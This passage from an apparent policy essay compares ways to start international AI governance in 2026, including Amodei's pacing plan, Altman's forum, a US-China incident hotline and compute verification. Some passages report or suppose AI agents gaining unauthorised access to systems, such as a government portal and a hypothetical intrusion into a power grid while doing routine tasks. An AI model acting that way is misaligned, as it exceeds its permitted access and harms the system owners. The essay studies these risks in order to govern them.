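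2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third could become rules fairly soon and would address two of the largest gaps in the present arrangements. The first is a goal that no developer can yet guarantee its most capable models will meet. The fourth is so broad that almost any government could accept it without changing anything.

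The Compact is still a proposal, with no agreed text. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Those details should show whether the guardrails are specific enough for one government to check what another is doing.

Britain's order is defensible because a strict British law would cover only part of the frontier industry, and a developer that disliked it could move some of its work abroad. Principles that the United States and China also accepted would reduce that risk. But this argument applies less to some measures than to others. A short law giving the AI Security Institute a right of access to models would fit any plausible version of the third guardrail. It would also make Britain more persuasive at the G20, where Britain will ask others to accept independent checks that British law does not currently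 require.

Waiting also has risks, because at the rate given earlier, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance will drop by about two-thirds in the year before the summit. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then. Britain is at least building expertise in the meantime, so it will have many of the people needed for a treaty before it has the legal powers. The Budget committed another £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries.

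### Democracies first

Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* makes the usual argument for starting with democracies, which is that they have a substantial lead in compute and that countries that lead in AI can shape the norms that govern it. A more practical argument is that even friendly countries lack common standards. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have decided when a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Governments that already share intelligence and trust one another's courts should be able to agree on a benchmark faster than rivals could.

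The best-known plan of this kind comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. It has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law may forbid it.
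3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei divides the third step into four levels. The lowest is a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. The second is a requirement to test powerful models before release, and the third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). The highest is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

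Amodei thinks companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order, so the plan does not require waiting for democracies to agree before involving China. Washington could negotiate with Beijing about biological weapons before democracies had agreed on anything about the pace of training. The numbering reflects the difficulty of the steps more than their dates. However, an agreement on pace does depend on someone confirming what is happening inside the companies, and evaluators in American offices cannot do that for Chinese developers.

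The leaders of rival companies were supportive. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators as well, and Elon Musk said he agreed with Amodei, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. None of the three specified a rate of progress, as The New Indian Express pointed out, so their endorsements committed them to little.

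Governments were less helpful. On 13 September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. The next day he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option, though Amodei had not proposed a halt. The plan's second step needs help from the American government, so it ran into trouble in Washington before China's attitude could matter. The first step did better, because the White House's September accord with AI companies encouraged similar reviews across the industry.

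By the end of November Amodei had turned to national law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research, and has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

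This adjustment was sensible because a law binds American companies whether or not the allies are ready, and does not require rivals to negotiate a pact that might break competition law. The adjustment also leaves the international part of the plan less developed than the domestic part. In the sequel, Amodei still wants the United States to seek agreement with China while keeping its export controls, and he praises the White House for agreeing to an incident hotline.

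### Would a democratic agreement make China easier to persuade?

Beijing's first response to Amodei's essay was hostile. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and called for continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

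The tone may also harm the plan at home. In the letter *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. Falcucci accepts that the study did not examine political leaders and that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but recommends talking more about what both countries stand to lose.

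Despite this hostility, the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, the same month that Trump and Xi Jinping had planned to meet, on the 24th. The agreement shows that the two countries can cooperate on a small matter soon after a public quarrel. It is weaker evidence that they would agree to limit AI development, which would require both to give up far more.

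Amodei's larger claim is that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would create more room to negotiate limits. In the earlier racing example, with a prize of 100, the two states' minimum shares were 64 and 16 when both agreed that the leader had an 80% chance of winning. If chip controls raise that chance to 95%, the minimum shares become 76 and 4. Both pairs add up to 80, so a deal leaves 20 to divide in either case. A wider lead therefore gets the leader better terms, but it makes a deal more likely only if it persuades an overconfident rival that the rival is losing.

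A greater fear of disaster, by contrast, leaves more to bargain over. If both states thought the chance of disaster was 40% instead of 20%, their minimum shares would add up to only 60, leaving 40 to divide. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, as described by The New Indian Express, reaches a similar conclusion. In one of the four situations it models, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake. This situation ends if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if the supply of chips shrinks. If so, giving Beijing evidence about dangerous incidents should do more for a later agreement than tightening chip controls. Yet by Sinha's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

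The lead would also widen too slowly. Widening it would take three to five years, but Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Even so, democracies need not wait for China. Common rules for testing models could make later talks easier, because negotiators could start from a text already tried in practice. If the United States accepted the rules, it would also show that it can bind its own companies. The Chinese criticism was mostly about containment, and a testing standard that any country may adopt does not contain anyone. Democracies could improve their chances of an agreement with China by agreeing on such standards separately from any plan to deny it chips.

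### Altman's forum

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already proposed a different sort of club in a July 2026 Financial Times article. He called for a US-led international forum that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would include government representatives and independent experts. It would also oversee AI companies to protect against commercial pressure to race, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026).

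AI CEOs proposed a global standards forum for advanced models at the G7 summit in June, a week after Washington restricted access to Anthropic's models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI hoped that common standards would help "democratic countries" keep their access, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. An OpenAI official said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney once chaired. China belongs to that board, so the comparison suggests a wider membership than Lehane described.

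Access to the models gives hesitant governments a reason to join the forum, which Amodei's plan largely lacks. The value of that access depends on the United States keeping its word and on the models being hard to replace, and the forum would control neither. Washington had just shown that it could withdraw access within days. Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable, according to KPBS, so a country that disliked the forum's rules could use those instead. Altman argues that such a forum would stop power from becoming too concentrated, but ECO notes that a central role for the United States is in tension with that aim.

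OpenAI's proposals have given the United States a more prominent role over the year. At the February summit in New Delhi, Altman said the world might need something like the IAEA that could respond quickly to change, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reported. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by September the company was calling for a global coalition under American leadership. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), it also asked the United States to lead on standards for self-improving AI, days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council. The coalition and the agency could fit together if American standards later became the agency's rules. But a government that joined the coalition for access to American models would not have agreed to inspections, and China is unlikely to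 join a body led by a country it believes is trying to contain it.

### The United States and China first

Starting with the United States and China would cover the two largest AI powers, but an alternative is for the United States to act alone. mtslive argues in *America First* that only one country can produce a frontier model, and that the supposed need for global coordination rests on a fear that China might overtake the United States. If that fear is exaggerated, American law could slow frontier development without a treaty.

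How well this works depends on the size of the American lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and both advance at the same pace. If American developers then slow to half speed and China does not slow down, China catches up after 18 months. By then the frontier is where it would have been after nine months without the slowdown, so the slowdown has delayed it by nine months. With a gentler slowdown, China takes longer to catch up, but the total delay is the same. As long as China keeps its pace, the United States can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead before losing first place.

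| American lead | American speed | Chinese speed | China catches up after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 50% | 100% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | 75% | 100% | 36 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 50% | 80% | 30 months | 15 months |

The last row covers the possibility that Chinese developers slow down when American ones do. American security agencies have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If Chinese progress does depend to some extent on American models, a unilateral American slowdown gains more time than the American lead alone would suggest.

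In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might give researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. That is longer than a lead of 6 to 12 months allows, unless China also slows down or the lead grows. The November measures are much smaller. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The United States' lead is long enough for it to take measures of that size alone.

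Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead would allow. Much of the disagreement about whether to start with Congress or with China is therefore about how much time safety research needs. Someone who wants a few extra months can begin with national law, but a ten-year slowdown requires bringing China into negotiations before the lead runs out.

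Lifland's proposal combines the two. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, American developers would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would be more believable than a speech because the United States would be giving something up. But each month of it would shorten the American lead by a month, so Beijing would have a reason to keep talking without signing anything. A pause with a fixed end date would reduce this problem.

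Legal scholars at LawAI give another reason to approach China early. They argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is. The earlier bargaining example supports this only if both sides know the race is close, but Trump believes the United States is ahead. A closer race might make that belief harder to hold and so help a deal, or it might frighten Washington into going faster.

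Supporters of bilateral talks mostly recommend a modest start. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress argued that nobody should expect a treaty from it, but that the two governments should begin to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating such a dialogue as an arms control negotiation. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* suggests narrow bilateral understandings on dangers that both countries are vulnerable to. Norms that worked could then spread to other states. The proposal acknowledges that its political prospects are poor.

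The most serious objection to a deal between the United States and China is that it would not bind anyone else. About 10% of the world's compute lies outside the two countries. Suppose they capped the size of training runs, and a developer elsewhere had one-thirtieth of the compute needed to train a model at the cap. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model kept falling at its past rate, that developer could match the model in about three years without buying more chips. The requirement might fall more slowly if the two leaders did less research, or the developer might catch up sooner by buying more chips. American and Chinese companies could also move training to data centres in a country outside the deal.

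So a bilateral limit would last for a few years and then need more members. Those years would be worth having, which is a good reply to the objection that two countries cannot solve the problem. Washington and Beijing should therefore decide at the start how others may join. The first states to approach would be those that host large data centres or make chips and chipmaking equipment. If the two countries presented these states with a finished text, some might do better by refusing to sign and attracting the business that the agreement had displaced.

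### Everyone first

A universal forum gives every state a say before the rules exist. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, where the UN Secretary-General called for a global governance system. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN's forum is making progress, company leaders now have seats at international meetings, and China wants to build alternative institutions. Participants in the summer's meetings generally agreed that independent evaluation of AI should extend beyond government institutes. They also wanted more data on how AI performs in real use, but recognised that collecting it would be hard.

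That is a fair result for a first meeting that could not bind anyone. It gave governments without frontier developers a regular place to raise their concerns, but it did not change the pace of frontier development.

The main argument for beginning with everyone is legitimacy. A country that helped write a rule is more likely to enforce it, and the bilateral deal described above would eventually depend on countries that neither Washington nor Beijing can command. China is also competing for their support. Xi has called for a framework for AI governance among Global South countries, while presenting China as a pioneer of open-source AI. If the United States and its allies offered these countries only finished rules, the Chinese alternative would look more attractive.

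In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both states and AI companies, consider how fast frontier AI should advance. The other starting points leave this decision to people who gain power or money from AI, a problem the assembly would address. But an assembly cannot inspect a data centre or fine a company. It would need governments to act on its recommendations, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, could ignore them.

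The usual objection to starting with everyone is that it is slow. A body that seeks agreement among nearly two hundred states will tend to produce late or weak rules, and much of its discussion will have little to do with frontier AI. The best reply is that some of its work does not need to be fast. Governments can discuss principles at the UN, informed by a UN scientific panel, while a smaller group negotiates about dangerous models. The two efforts conflict only if the smaller group has to wait for universal approval, or if it treats the wider discussion as a reason not to consult anyone else.

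Chesterman and Hall's call for an early agency is easier to defend if a universal forum establishes what the agency is for and how poorer countries would take part, but does not decide whether to stop a particular training run. A forum of all countries is too slow to make that decision, however legitimate it may be.

### Middle powers without the two largest states

Countries such as Britain, Canada, France, India and Japan could also begin without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and they have a strong motive to do so. The measures Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow any other country trying to catch up, as The New Indian Express observes of India. The American cut-off in June gave even close allies a reason to want some independence.

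Countries that want a say in standards but cannot afford frontier models could pool their resources, as The Korea Times suggests. If every country other than the United States and China combined its computing power, the total would be about two-thirds of China's and less than one-seventh of America's. Much of it would already be in use, and the owners would have to agree on what to train. A joint model might be good enough for public services or research, but it would probably not let its builders control how fast frontier AI advances.

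Middle powers have more influence as customers and regulators. A group of large markets could refuse to buy an advanced model for government use unless independent evaluators had tested it, and could share the results so that developers did not have to repeat the tests in every country. The group could also agree on a common incident report and require it from any company that sells to its members. None of these steps requires US agreement. The main weakness is that a developer can withhold its best model from markets that set these requirements, or the US government can block access to it, and the customers may then drop their requirements. A larger group would be harder to refuse, but developers could still train dangerous models that they never offered for sale.

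Britain's Manchester Compact is a cautious version of this approach. Britain, a middle power, would draft the standards but seek agreement from the United States and China through the G20. If either refused, Britain could offer the same technical standards to willing governments outside the G20 process. Britain would be wise to write them so that the incident reports and independent checks still work if one of the two countries stays out.

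## Is a crisis hotline a good first step?

A hotline requires less of governments than almost any other step in the plans above. It needs only a few officials on each side and doesn't limit anyone's AI. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure, because it lowers the risk of misunderstanding without reducing what either side can do. *Trust by Design* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, describes measures ranging from declarations of principles to incident notification and joint verification. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, though they have published very little about how it would work.

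### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would establish one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, with discussions to begin in four to eight weeks, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. However, the White House's official list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. In early September, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held no official AI talks since May 2024.

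On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the dialogue now existed. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

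Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that evening, and China published its own list the next day. Both governments promised a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, and places the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and places the exchange "in November".

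The White House also wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The term mostly reflects Trump's taste, since he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for something far more advanced than an ordinary AI agent, so in a crisis, an official who wanted to avoid an awkward call could argue that the term doesn't cover such an agent.

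China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries would conclude as soon as possible. This item does not appear in Tulsa Today's version of the American list. There may therefore be two channels, and nobody has said which would handle an AI system that breaks into a military supplier.

Trump set a limit on the talks the day after the visit, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent sounded more ambitious in November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

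The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The main reported result on AI was about warfare. Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

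The military understanding is known only from one American official's description. It is broader than the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but neither government has said what makes an operation "major", or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. They also have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

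Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

### What a working channel has to specify

Two officials who can phone each other have a basic channel, but it will help in an emergency only if their governments have agreed in advance what counts as an incident, who answers, how fast, what evidence they share and what happens afterwards. The September statements settle none of this. Researchers have filled some of the gaps, including Karson and Koh of the think tank IAPS. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, contains a more elaborate design.

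| Question | Public statements, September to November 2026 | Researchers' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | No definition | A discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) |
| Who answers? | Nobody named | The State Department with the US AI institute; China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator (Karson and Koh) |
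| How fast? | Nothing | Faster than diplomatic cables and existing hotlines (Karson and Koh) |
| What evidence? | Nothing | Technical facts, but no intelligence and no blame (Karson and Koh) |
| What follows? | A general dialogue on risks and benefits | Consultation and a review after each incident (Godek and Elmgren) |

Defining which incidents justify using a hotline is hard. Under Karson and Koh's definition, July's break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, because it put no lives at risk and called for no large-scale response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a wider test, under which even a harmless near miss can justify an alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share. A sensible channel would probably use both definitions, the narrow one for urgent calls and the wide one for regular exchanges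 between technical staff.

Who answers the hotline also matters. Bessent and He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, are economic officials, and neither the Treasury nor a vice premier's office tests AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise follow-up, an endorsement from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Even those agencies would depend on the company that runs the system. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the private sector was a key missing element.

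### An AI agent in the power grid

Suppose an American company gives an AI agent a routine task, and the agent breaks into a Chinese electricity company's control network to complete it. A similar incident occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Australia, as a US ally, had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have reason to suspect one.

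The Chinese operator finds the intruder after six hours. It sees traffic coming from rented servers in the United States, as it might in an intelligence operation. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, so if Beijing used it, the conversation would start at hour 54. By then, the agent might still be active, and Chinese officials might have decided how to respond.

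Washington now has to show that it did not order the intrusion. A denial is worth little, because a guilty government would deny it too. Better evidence is anything that a real attacker would be reluctant to give:

- A call before China has noticed the intruder gives up surprise.
- Shutting down the agent and cancelling its accounts gives up access that a spy would want to keep.
- A list of every machine the agent entered, and of the flaws it used, lets the Chinese operator compare the American account with its own records and close the holes.

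The company's logs would also show what it had asked the agent to do, but the American side would supply them and could have edited them. If the company had deposited a digital fingerprint of each log with an outside body when the log was made, China could detect later changes, but not whether the company had left something unlogged.

To illustrate what such a channel needs, suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. Bayes' rule then gives Beijing's new estimate after an early American call or after no call.

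| Situation | Chance an innocent government calls | Chance a guilty one calls | Estimate of guilt after a call | Estimate of guilt after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channel works well | 80% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| False calls are easy | 80% | 70% | 27% | 39% |
| Companies tell their government late | 30% | 20% | 22% | 33% |

When false calls are easy to make, a call hardly changes Beijing's mind, so it makes sense to insist on evidence. The last row shows that domestic rules matter too, because an innocent government cannot report an incident it has not heard about, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let developers wait 15 days before reporting one. Karson and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that waiting for it to mature may take too long. They are probably right, but the first row shows that silence becomes more suspicious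 as the channel works better. A government that promises to call and then learns of an incident late may therefore look guiltier than if it had promised nothing.

Karson and Koh would keep questions of blame out of the channel and handle clearly hostile, state-ordered incidents elsewhere. That would help keep politics out of the channel, but six hours into this incident, nobody in Beijing knows whether it is a state-ordered attack. The officials on duty would have to take the call anyway and decide later where the case belongs. Washington would also have doubts about sending the list of flaws. If American companies use the same software, Chinese hackers could use the list to attack them, and Trump has said he does not want to open up to China.

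### Do hotlines lead to deeper agreements?

Supporters of starting small often cite the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Moscow and Washington, using teletype machines instead of telephones. The partial nuclear test ban followed within weeks, though the timing alone does not show that the hotline led to the treaty.

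The dates suggest that the hotline did not lead to the test ban. The superpowers and Britain signed the ban on 5 August 1963, after years of talks, and the hotline did not start working until 30 August. The Cuban missile crisis more likely produced both agreements.

The hotline did lead to some closely related steps. In 1971, eight years after it was set up, the two governments agreed to upgrade it with satellites and to notify each other of accidental or unauthorised incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both steps only extended the hotline's original purpose. It had already proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. An AI channel would have to carry very similar messages.

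The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further, because it regulated behaviour as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other at close range. The agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required clear signals, and brought officers from the two navies together every year to review complaints. It cannot have prepared the way for the SALT I missile agreements either, because it was signed on 25 May 1972, one day before they were, and they had taken two and a half years to negotiate.

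The naval agreement did produce a durable habit of cooperation. A 1973 protocol extended its protection to civilian ships, the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations, and in 1989 the two countries adopted similar rules for their armed forces more generally. But the agreement never required either navy to give up a ship. The two precedents are good evidence that modest arrangements can prevent accidents, but not that they lead to limits on weapons.

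### Calls that nobody answered

Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. Karson and Koh recount that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the link between the defence ministries unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

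Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and China have held talks on sea and air safety since 1998. They argue that the two countries can sustain this kind of dialogue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see some value in it. That is true in ordinary years, but China cancelled these talks too after Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until April 2024. Karson and Koh recommend civilian agencies as hosts because military channels are especially exposed to political shocks. That should help a little, although China also suspended talks on climate change, a civilian subject, in August 2022.

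One common explanation is that Beijing thinks military hotlines make American operations near China's coast safer, which it does not want. The Soviet navy also operated close to American ships and had more to gain from rules that protected both sides. If this is right, the AI channel's prospects depend on whether China expects to benefit from the calls.

There is some reason to think China would want a hotline. Karson and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The best-known cases of AI agents acting without permission have also involved American companies, so China might at first receive more warnings than it sends. But China still might not answer during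 a confrontation over Taiwan, when an unexplained intrusion would look most like an attack.

Frequent use would make it harder for either government to ignore calls. If technical staff speak every month and make test calls in between, a government that stops answering has to break a routine. The other side also finds out before it needs help, whereas a line that both sides save for emergencies can fail without anyone knowing.

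### Could an easy step replace the harder ones?

The main objection to starting with a hotline is that leaders may stop there. They can present it as proof that they are dealing with AI, while the race continues and officials who might have worked on limits spend their time on procedures. Trump's comments after the September summit fit this worry, since he welcomed the cooperation but said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Harjani called the notification system an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but expected it to do little to reduce competition. China might also demand concessions in return for taking part, as Karson and Koh say it has done with earlier bilateral mechanisms.

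Even a small effect of this kind would matter. Suppose the channel is worth 2 units by itself and a later agreement on limits would be worth 100. The channel would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of that agreement by more than two percentage points, a change too small to measure.

A channel can also train the people a later agreement would need. They would learn who their counterparts are, agree on definitions and find out what information each government is willing to release. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a notification system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking". Brookings similarly recommends frequent contact between technical experts in government, and would leave red lines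 and restrictions on releasing models until a gradual process has restored some trust.

The reply is convincing, however, only if the channel has permanent staff, a schedule of meetings and a review after every incident. The official talks of May 2024 produced no habits, as more than two years passed before the governments arranged another round. Senior American officials also change with each administration, and they may take what they learn with them. The September statements provided for one further exchange, in November, but not for permanent staff, a regular schedule or incident reviews.

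On balance, the channel is still worth building, because in 2026 it would take little away from other efforts. Washington was unwilling to negotiate limits on AI development, with or without a hotline. If that changed, it would be a mistake to make talks on limits wait until the channel had built enough trust, as Brookings' order would. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline and the test ban in the same summer, and signed their naval and missile agreements in the same week.

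## Must verification be ready before limits are agreed?

Unlike a hotline, a limit on AI training probably cannot work without inspectors, because each side would gain by breaking the limit in secret. Governments could develop ways to check on one another first and negotiate limits once the methods work, or agree on limits first and work out the checking afterwards.

By Fearon's reasoning, a government that fears a rival's secret lead will accept a limit only if it expects to catch cheating quickly. Poor verification tools also lead to crude limits. According to the Institute for Progress, a reliable agreement today would probably require governments to rely on large-scale inspections or close data centres altogether, but data centres also run the models that people already use. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that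 if a treaty did shut the data centres, better verification tools would allow them to reopen.

Suppose a government values the safety it would gain from a limit at 30. If closing data centres is the only reliable check, and the government puts that loss at 50, it will refuse the limit. If better tools let the data centres keep running existing models while training stops, the loss might fall to 10, and the government would accept without trusting its rival any more than before.

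The argument for agreeing on limits first is that an agreement would create a reason to fund verification tools and show engineers what to build. The Institute for Progress reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising methods are too far from a commercial product for industry to develop alone. Few customers want a device that proves compliance with a treaty before there is a treaty. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by Amodo, a hardware firm that makes such tools, asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. A draft limit would identify those claims.

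Some buyers will pay for verification tools even before a limit is agreed. Customers of AI companies want to know which model is answering them, and the US government wants to know where exported chips have gone. Work on both problems produces tools that a treaty could use. But commercial demand is much weaker for tools that check how a developer trains a model.

### Does waiting make checking harder?

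While engineers improve verification tools, chips spread and training takes less computing power. The Institute for Progress report estimates that training efficiency improves tenfold or more each year, counting improvements that developers make after the main training run. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about tenfold every two years. Suppose a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips three months to train today. In two years, the same job would take 2,000 chips at the slower rate and 200 at the faster one. A satellite can find a building with 20,000 AI chips, but 200 would fit in an ordinary server room. This is one reason the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) covers even clusters of little more than 16 chips.

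Chipmaking may also spread, which would make it harder for the few governments that can now insist on new chip features, such as meters, to do so. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, according to Ansari.

Adding features to new chips does not change the chips that companies have already installed. Suppose the number of AI chips doubles every year, old chips stay in use, and all new chips have a meter from some date onwards. After one year, half of all chips would have a meter. After two years it would be three-quarters, and after four years 94%. But there would still be as many chips without meters as on the first day, and each year of delay in introducing meters would double that number.

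These trends are a good reason to start work on verification early. They do not show that the limit should be agreed before verification is ready, unless the prospect of a limit prompts that work.

Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, though Scher describes the paper as early work. Research ideas are harder to detect than large-scale computing because they need no large buildings and little power, so governments that waited until they could verify limits on all three would wait much longer than those that began with compute.

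### What would one side check, and how?

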